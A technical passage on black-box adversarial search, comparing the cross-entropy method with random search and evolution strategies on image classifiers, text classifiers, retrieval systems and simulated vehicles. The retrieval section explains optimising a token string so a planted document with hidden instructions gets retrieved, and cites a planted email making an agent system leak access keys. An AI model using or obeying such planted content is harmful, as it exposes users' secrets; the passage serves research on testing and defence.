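A random baseline would have made one of their results easier to interpret. With a limit of 0.01 and no penalty, differential evolution and GEN each succeeded on 2.60 per cent of images, and INFO and JADE each succeeded on 1.30 per cent. All four had their first success at a count of 1.0, with no variation. Like INFO's successes at the looser limit, these apparently came from the random starting candidates, so random search would have found them too.

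The average number of queries counts only successful runs, so it can make an unreliable search look efficient. A search that succeeds on its first query in 10 per cent of runs and fails in the rest would average 1 query. It would appear a hundred times as efficient as a search that succeeds in every run after 100 queries. Plotting the share of all runs that have succeeded against the number of queries avoids this problem because it includes failed runs. The curve should cover the whole query budget, since one search may lead early and the other late.

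For random search, the expected curve has a simple form. If a fraction p of the draws succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each random Gaussian draw has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 queries and 95 per cent after about 300. A tester who has estimated p from a moderate number of draws can calculate this chance for larger numbers of queries without running them, as long as those draws included more than a handful of successes.

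The number of runs matters as much as their length. A tester needs about 93 independent runs of each search to detect a difference between success rates of 50 and 70 per cent, with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. Ten runs of each would usually be too few. Running both searches on the same images or recordings helps, because some targets are easier than others for any search.

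Research on fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it randomly altered inputs, offers a way to judge whether runs are long enough. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat each run many times and estimate the share of executions that trigger a bug. They separately consider whether the runs are long enough, which requires that the share measured so far be close to the long-run share for every fuzzer in the comparison. They applied the framework to nine fuzzers and 18 software benchmarks.

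The bug rate, or the share of queries that cause a failure, is the wrong measure for most attackers in adversarial search. Once a Gaussian has narrowed around one successful perturbation, nearly every further query succeeds, so the search has a high bug rate even though it has found only one distinct failure. Another search might find five different failures at a far lower rate. The number of distinct failures is a better measure for a tester who wants variety, and the time to the first success is better for an attacker who needs only one.

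A third search that moves the mean as the cross-entropy method does, but leaves the covariance at its starting value, would help explain any difference. If it did as well as the full method, the benefit would come from averaging the elites. If it did worse, the fitted covariance would be helping. If it did better, the fitted covariance would be doing harm, which is a real possibility with five elites in 1,004 dimensions.

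### When random search is enough

Random search is hard to beat when adversarial perturbations are common. If one candidate in 50 succeeds, a batch of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of containing a success, and three such batches have a 95 per cent chance. The attacker loses nothing by starting with random search, because if all 50 candidates fail, they can serve as the first iteration of a cross-entropy search.

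Random Gaussian search is also enough for a very small budget. An attacker with 50 queries and a planned batch size of 50 never reaches the first update. Smaller batches would allow an update, but in many dimensions an elite set of one or two candidates gives almost no information about which direction to search. Reserving the last query for the mean of the best few candidates raises the alignment from 0.07 to about 0.12 on a linear score in 1,004 dimensions.

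In a few dimensions, random draws cover most directions. With k = 3, the best of 100 draws has an alignment of 0.99. Random search can therefore work well for attacks that vary only a handful of parameters, like the position, size and angle of a sticker. But if the successful region is tiny, such as one combination in a million, random search is slow even in three dimensions.

Random search can also finish sooner than cross-entropy search, but only if the tester can run most of the simulations in parallel. Suppose each search uses 25,000 simulations that take an hour each. With 25,000 machines, random search finishes in an hour, while a cross-entropy search with 50 candidates per iteration takes 500 hours and leaves most machines idle. With 1,000 machines, random search takes 25 hours, and so does a cross-entropy search with 25 iterations of 1,000 candidates.

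Even then, the tester can average the best draws, as the cross-entropy method does. On a linear score with k = 1,004, averaging the best tenth of a single batch of 25,000 draws gives an alignment of 0.94, the same as 500 successive updates with a fixed covariance. Scoring that mean takes one more simulation. Successive updates help when the slope changes as the mean moves, because one large batch measures the slope only around the starting point.

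Random search can also estimate how often the system fails under a given kind of noise, which the cross-entropy method can't do without weighting its samples. If 1,000 independent draws produce no failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such draws would cause one. This bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, and it doesn't establish what the worst perturbation would do. A cross-entropy search that finds no failure gives no comparable bound, because its later candidates come from distributions that depend on earlier scores.

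### When cross-entropy does worse

The cross-entropy method can do worse than random search when the scores lead it away from the best perturbation. On the two-peak function of Kroese and colleagues, it usually converges to the lower peak if it starts from a narrow Gaussian with mean −6 and standard deviation 2. Random search from the same Gaussian has a constant chance of drawing a point near the higher peak at 2. About one in 14,000 draws scores higher than the lower peak, so 25,000 draws include at least one such point 84 per cent of the time.

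Starting with a wide sampling distribution avoids the problem, so the example doesn't show that random search is better in general. The problem matters when the size limit on perturbations prevents a wide start, or when the perturbations that slightly lower the classifier's confidence lie in a different region from those that change its answer.

When the scores contain no information, cross-entropy search can still narrow to an arbitrary region. Suppose a program picks five arbitrary elites whenever all 50 candidates tie. After 22 such iterations (1,100 queries) at Russo's settings without the regulariser, the mean has moved about 21 from the start, and the candidates scatter only about 10 around it. Random search would have used the same queries to test independent directions, each with the same chance of success.

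An attacker can protect against both problems by drawing some candidates in every iteration from the starting Gaussian. Reserving five of 50 uses a tenth of the budget and preserves some chance of finding a distant success. But in the two-peak example, 2,500 reserved draws would find a point above the lower peak only about 17 per cent of the time, and a single such candidate might not be enough to move the rest of the search. Updating the Gaussian only when the scores in a batch differ, and restarting from a different mean when a run stalls, would use less of the budget.

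## Results on image classifiers, language models and simulated vehicles

Researchers have tested the cross-entropy method on language models and simulated vehicles. None of the image comparisons below includes it, so the evidence for images comes from similar search methods.

### How the image attacks update

The natural evolution strategies attack, which Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018, draws candidates around the current perturbation μ. Each candidate is μ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a vector of standard Gaussian numbers and the spread σ stays fixed. As Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, describe the attack, it uses the scores to estimate a gradient and then keeps only the sign of each entry:

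μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + η sign(∑ S(xᵢ)εᵢ),

where η is the step size. The attacker then moves the result back inside the size limit. Keeping only the signs makes sense under an L∞ limit, because the best perturbation for a linear score has every entry at +r or −r.

NATTACK also moves only the mean and leaves the spread fixed. Its update is

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + (η/(Nσ)) ∑ zᵢεᵢ,

where zᵢ is the score of candidate i minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Candidates with below-average scores get negative weights and push the mean away. A cross-entropy search with a fixed spread adds up the same εᵢ, but gives each elite candidate a weight of 1/N_e and the others zero.

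On a linear score, using every candidate is more efficient than averaging only the best ones. With 300 candidates and a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers, the alignment between NATTACK's first step and the slope is about 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the mean of the best 27 per cent (original calculations). But a single extreme score can dominate NATTACK's sum. If one of the 300 candidates scores far above the rest, its weight is about 17 and every other weight is about −0.06. In a cross-entropy search with 30 elites, that candidate would have a weight of one thirtieth in the mean.

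The two earlier attacks also enforce the size limit at different stages. NATTACK brings each candidate within the limit before scoring it but uses the uncorrected sample in the update, while Ilyas and colleagues correct the perturbation after each step. Li and colleagues consider NATTACK's order more stable and say that it makes a major difference in practice.

CMA-ES updates the mean, the covariance and a separate overall step size, using only the ranks of the scores. In Square Attack, the attacker adds squares of different sizes and colours to the image and keeps each change that raises the score, without using a search distribution. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents a newer attack, RIBA, which learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry, like a cross-entropy search with a diagonal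 covariance. Instead of selecting an elite set, RIBA trains a small neural network, the critic, on all past queries to predict scores. The attacker then adjusts the Gaussian to raise the predicted score.

| Search | What changes after scoring | Weight of each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | mean and covariance | equal for elites, zero for the rest |
| Natural evolution strategies attack | mean | its score, then only the sign of each summed entry |
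| NATTACK | mean | its standardised score |
| CMA-ES | mean, covariance and step size | depends on rank |
| Square Attack | one current perturbation | each change kept or discarded |
| RIBA | mean and one standard deviation per entry | indirect, through the critic |

RIBA also rewards a wide Gaussian during training, for the same purpose as smoothing and the regulariser in the cross-entropy method. RIBA reuses old queries far more, making 40 updates to the critic and 120 to the Gaussian for every new query.

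### Head-to-head results on images

The older comparisons favour CMA-ES. Qiu and colleagues tested three evolution strategies on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, allowing each 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the percentage of images on which each strategy changed the classifier's answer.

| L∞ limit | (1+1) strategy | Natural evolution strategies | CMA-ES | Median queries, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
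| 0.01 | 22.13 | 35.70 | 83.53 | 1,276 |
| 0.03 | 48.61 | 71.01 | 99.60 | 335 |
| 0.05 | 70.68 | 89.83 | 99.87 | 21 |
| 0.09 | 95.25 | 98.94 | 100.00 | 1 |

At the two looser limits, the median attack ended within the first batch of 25 candidates, before CMA-ES had made an update. Random noise was therefore enough for at least half the images. The tighter limits test the search better, and CMA-ES had its largest lead there. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.09 per cent of images, while neither rival exceeded 7 per cent.

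The comparison put natural evolution strategies at a disadvantage because Qiu and colleagues set its population size to 1. A single random draw gives a very poor estimate of a gradient in 3,072 dimensions. The results support using batches of candidates, but they give little evidence of how natural evolution strategies would perform with 25 or 300 candidates per step.

Li and colleagues tested NATTACK against 13 defences published in 2018 or 2019, nine on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. It succeeded on every image against six defences and on more than 90 per cent of images against five others. The standard limit was 600 iterations of 300 candidates, or 180,000 queries per image. They retuned the step size and batch size for images on which the attack had failed, so the final success rates don't come from one fixed setting. Adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on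 attacked images, remained among the strongest defences.

By September 2026, attacks needed far fewer queries to defeat ordinary classifiers. Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack and SimBA, which adds or subtracts one randomly chosen direction at a time. They allowed 10,000 queries and attacked only images the classifier had labeled correctly. The query counts are averages and medians over successful attacks.

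| Target and L∞ limit | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 0.031 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, 0.05 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, 0.05 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
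| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA's clearest lead is on the CIFAR-10 classifier, but Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on that classifier and ran the other attacks with the settings suggested for them. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed fewer queries on average, but RIBA needed fewer on difficult images. Over the hardest 5 per cent for Inception-v3, RIBA's median was 1,484 queries and Square Attack's was 2,442.

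Given these results, a cross-entropy search has little room to improve on RIBA against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. With 50 candidates per iteration, it would make its first update after 50 queries, and by then RIBA has fooled the classifier on half the images.

Against a CIFAR-10 classifier defended by adversarial training, RIBA succeeded on only 18 of 100 images. PGD, a strong white-box attack, also succeeded on 18 with 10,000 gradient steps. A better black-box search would probably have gained little, since an attack that used gradients did no better.

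RIBA depends on the scale of the score. When Krone and colleagues used the difference of log-probabilities as the score instead of the difference of probabilities, the average number of queries fell from 579 to 107. A cross-entropy search would gain less from this change because it is rank-based, and the two scores often rank candidates the same way.

Krone and colleagues also ran RIBA with 64 candidates per batch. It needed 13 batches on average instead of 107 single queries, but the total number of queries rose to about 830. The cross-entropy method and CMA-ES also work in batches by design, although Krone and colleagues describe batching for a single image as unique to RIBA.

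### The August 2026 benchmark

Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven general-purpose optimisers: an evolutionary algorithm (GEN), differential evolution (DE), three self-adjusting versions of it (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the Grey Wolf Optimizer (GWO) and INFO, which works with weighted averages of candidates. Differential evolution makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. Each method had 500 candidates per iteration and at most 500 iterations, for a maximum of 250,000 queries. The table shows success rates in per cent with the penalty weight set to 0.1.

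| Method | CIFAR-10, r = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.2 | ImageNet, r = 0.1 | ImageNet, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 3.90 | 59.74 | 74.03 | 80 | 100 |
| GEN | 2.60 | 61.04 | 97.40 | 90 | 100 |
| GWO | 0.00 | 32.47 | 62.34 | 90 | 100 |
| INFO | 1.30 | 25.97 | 53.25 | 50 | 85 |
| JADE | 2.60 | 50.65 | 81.82 | 80 | 100 |
| SADE | 1.30 | 37.66 | 66.23 | 80 | 100 |
| SHADE | 2.60 | 40.26 | 89.61 | 80 | 95 |

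The limit on perturbation size affects the success rate more than the choice of method does. On CIFAR-10, even the best method fails on almost every image at a limit of 0.01, while the worst succeeds on more than half at 0.2. No method succeeded on ImageNet at 0.01. The ImageNet percentages are all multiples of 5, which suggests that about 20 images were tested, so a difference of one or two images is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

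Some results cast doubt on how well the searches ran. Without the penalty, every successful CIFAR-10 attack had a reported count of 1.0, whichever method Zarzecki and Arabas used. They call this the number of queries, but it more likely counts iterations of 500 candidates. If so, up to 499 further iterations produced no more successes. A working optimiser should have found at least a few, so these runs may have stopped early or contained an error. The runs with a penalty are better evidence because they include later successes.

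Even those runs compare badly with attacks designed for images. At r = 0.1, none of the seven methods exceeded a success rate of 82 per cent on CIFAR-10 at any penalty weight. In the experiment by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on every image with a limit a third as large and an average of 147 queries. The classifiers were different, but the gap is large. The starting candidates may explain part of it, because Zarzecki and Arabas drew each entry uniformly between −r and r. On a linear score, random entries of exactly −r or +r would have about 1.7 times the effect.

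Zarzecki and Arabas's local search gave different results with different random seeds, from which they infer that the problem has many local optima. The search starts from zero and raises randomly chosen pixel values, keeping each change that doesn't lower the score. Once the classifier's answer changes, the search shrinks the altered values one by one as far as it can.

The search stops at the boundary between two answers, and even a linear classifier has countless points on that boundary. A different order of pixels would lead to a different stopping point even if the score had only one peak, so different results don't establish that there are many peaks. A better test would run an ordinary hill climb from many starting points and check whether the end points remain separate when the search can change all pixels together.

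The benchmark is most useful here for running the missing experiment. A cross-entropy search with 500 candidates per iteration would fit within its existing budget.

### From a Gaussian to a table of words

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or word pieces), so an attacker can't add a small Gaussian change to it. For text, the cross-entropy method replaces the Gaussian with a table of probabilities, which has a row for each position and an entry for each token allowed there. The attacker makes a candidate by drawing one token from each row.

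The maximum likelihood fit is then found by counting. If 20 of 50 elite candidates have a certain word in position 3, its fitted probability there is 0.4. Smoothing works as it does for the Gaussian. If the old probability was 0.1 and α is 0.5, the smoothed one is 0.25. The rows are independent, so the table can't represent that two words work only in combination, just as a diagonal covariance can't represent correlations.

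Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, replaced words in a text with similar words. A language model proposed replacements that suited the context, and a thesaurus was used to remove those with a different meaning. Ni and colleagues gave all remaining options for a word the same starting probability. They drew 100 candidates per iteration, kept the best half and ran at most 50 iterations, or about 5,000 queries per text.

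Their score multiplies the damage to the classifier by the similarity in meaning between the new text and the original. The damage is 1 minus the probability of the correct class, but it stops rising once that probability falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Below that point another class must be more probable, so the attacker has no reason to distort the text further.

Ni and colleagues found that keeping half the candidates worked best among fractions from 0.1 to 0.9. This may be because their update has no smoothing, so a word that appears in none of the kept candidates gets a probability of zero and can never return. If a position has ten options and the choice doesn't affect the score, each option has a 35 per cent chance of disappearing in the first iteration when the attacker keeps 10 candidates, but only a 0.5 per cent chance when the attacker keeps 50.

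The cross-entropy attack was usually the most successful in the tests. Against BERT, an older language model, it changed the classification of 98.0 per cent of news articles, compared with 93.4 per cent for a particle swarm attack, which moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far. The cross-entropy attack also altered fewer words, 11.0 per cent against 21.6 per cent. On short film reviews the two had nearly equal success rates, at 96.5 and 96.6 per cent.

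Such comparisons mix the effects of the search, the score and the list of replacement words. Ni and colleagues therefore ran a particle swarm and a third search method with their own score, against a simpler news classifier. The cross-entropy method still had the highest success rate. Among the attacks covered here, this is the most direct evidence for the method, though it comes from one classifier and one dataset.

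All attacks did worse when the target returned only labels. The cross-entropy attack changed BERT's answer on 36.9 per cent of news articles, slightly more than the 36.1 per cent for the best competing attack. It reached 37.8 and 36.5 per cent against small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, compared with 34.5 and 33.2 per cent for the best competing attack.

Tied scores, the usual problem with label-only scoring, may have hindered the search. With an elite fraction of one half, the elite threshold is zero unless about half the candidates succeed. When the threshold is zero, the update rule as printed counts every candidate as elite, so the table changes only by chance. With a much smaller elite fraction, a few successes would be enough to raise the threshold above zero.

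### Attacking document retrieval

Many language-model systems search a collection of documents and give the best matches to the model. An attacker who can add a document may hide instructions in it, but they have no effect unless the system retrieves the document. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, used the cross-entropy method to find a short string of tokens that makes retrieval likely.

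The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one for the user's question and one for the planted document. An embedding model produces these vectors so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score differs for almost every candidate, and the attacker can compute it through the embedding model's public interface without seeing the other documents.

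Chang and colleagues searched over ten positions, each of which could hold any token in the vocabulary. They drew 5,000 candidates in each of 30 iterations, kept the best fifth and smoothed with α = 0.55. The 150,000 queries cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question on commercial services.

They tested 100 questions on each of 11 collections, some with millions of entries. For each question, they added a single document containing a string optimised for that question and checked whether the document ranked in the top five. It did so for nearly 100 per cent of questions on seven collections, and longer strings usually raised the rate above 80 per cent on the harder ones. Without the optimised string, the same document never ranked in the top five. Success depended mainly on how similar the genuine documents were to the question. In one collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average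 similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

Retrieval could lead to serious harm. In one test with several cooperating AI agents, a single planted email caused a system using GPT-4o, now an old model, to leak private access keys in more than 80 per cent of trials.

The search can't have tried most tokens at any given position. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a batch of 5,000 contains a particular token at a particular position 0.1 times on average. If the token isn't drawn, smoothing reduces its probability by more than half in each iteration, so over the whole run it has about a 17 per cent chance of appearing at that position. The high success rates imply that many tokens work well enough.

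Chang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for additive scores, in which every position contributes separately. They state that the method comes close to the best score in a number of iterations proportional to log V, where V is the vocabulary size, with a batch size that doesn't grow with V. This can't hold for every additive score. If there is only one position, and one token scores 1 while all others score 0, any search has to try about half the vocabulary on average to find that token. The guarantee must need a further condition, for instance that a fair share of tokens are almost as good as the best. Embedding models may satisfy this condition.

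The main comparisons were with the unaltered document and with a document that repeats the user's question. Both show that the optimised string helps, but not that the cross-entropy method would beat another search given 150,000 queries.

### Finding and counting failures of simulated vehicles

In vehicle testing, x describes a traffic situation, such as the starting speeds of nearby cars and the behaviour of their drivers. A tester may want to find a crash or to estimate how often crashes happen. Scoring runs only by whether they crash works poorly because nearly all runs score zero. The shortest time to collision during a run is a better score because it ranks near misses above uneventful drives.

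In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method to estimate the probability of dangerous events in simulated highway traffic. They report that their approach was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random simulation.

Estimating a probability requires the likelihood ratio, the weight that optimisation drops. Let f(x; u) be the density of ordinary traffic and f(x; v) the density from which the tester draws. The estimate is

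p̂ = (1/N) ∑ f(xᵢ; u)/f(xᵢ; v), summed over the runs that fail.

Suppose that ordinary traffic varies along one standard Gaussian number, x, and the vehicle crashes when x exceeds 4. The true crash probability is about 1 in 32,000. If the tester moves the mean of x to 4, half the runs crash, and the raw share of crashes overstates the probability by a factor of about 16,000. Weighting each crash by exp(8 − 4x) corrects for the move. About 450 runs then give a relative error of 10 per cent, compared with 3.2 million for plain simulation.

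The weights make estimation much more sensitive to dimension than a search for one failure. The mean of the elites always moves sideways somewhat at random, which does limited harm to a search. In estimation, an original calculation for Gaussians with equal spread shows that a sideways movement of length s multiplies the number of runs needed by e^(s²). With 100 elites, this factor is about 1.2 for 20 variables and 23,000 for 1,004 variables.

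A narrow Gaussian can also ruin an estimate of the failure rate. If the search distribution has half the ordinary variance or less in a direction that doesn't affect the failure, the weights have infinite variance. Most estimates then come out too low, and an occasional run with an enormous weight makes one far too high. Shrinking the distribution helps an attacker settle on one perturbation, but a tester who wants a failure rate has to keep it wide, keep the weights in the fit and stop once enough runs fail.

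Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) later criticised using the cross-entropy method for this task in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, which tests the commercial driver-assistance system OpenPilot. One difficulty is that the tester must choose a family of distributions in advance. If a vehicle crashes both when a car brakes suddenly and when another cuts in, a single Gaussian may concentrate on one type of crash and give the other almost no probability. The estimated failure rate would then usually be too low, even if the weights on the observed crashes looked stable.

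Multilevel splitting avoids these weights. The tester starts with ordinary traffic, keeps the runs that come closest to a crash and makes random variations of them that still follow the traffic distribution. If a tenth of the runs reach each new danger level, five levels correspond to a probability of 1 in 100,000. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, presents both the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting as ways to estimate failure probabilities.

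### Which targets suit the method

The cross-entropy method works best when the attacker can score many more candidates than there are important choices. Word replacement and the retrieval attack come close to this, because a text has few positions and many combinations of words are good enough. The method also suits driving scenarios with 5 to 20 parameters. A full image has thousands of values, so the method suits it only if the attacker can describe the perturbation with far fewer numbers.

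The practical number of candidates depends on the price and duration of each query. Querying an embedding model 150,000 times costs $0.21. Running 150,000 one-minute driving simulations would take 104 days on one machine. With 1,000 machines and batches of 5,000, they would take two and a half hours, so slow simulators remain practical if they can run in parallel.

The score must rank failed candidates usefully, as text similarity, class probabilities and time to collision all do. It doesn't have to be mathematically smooth, and it may jump when a vehicle hits a barrier or a word changes. A target that returns only labels usually doesn't provide a useful ranking, so the attacker needs either a starting distribution that often produces successes or a different search method.

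When a usable gradient exists, as in the poisoning experiment, a method that follows it will usually need far fewer evaluations than the cross-entropy method. Square Attack or RIBA is a better first choice for undefended image classifiers when gradients are unavailable, since both often succeed within the first hundred queries.
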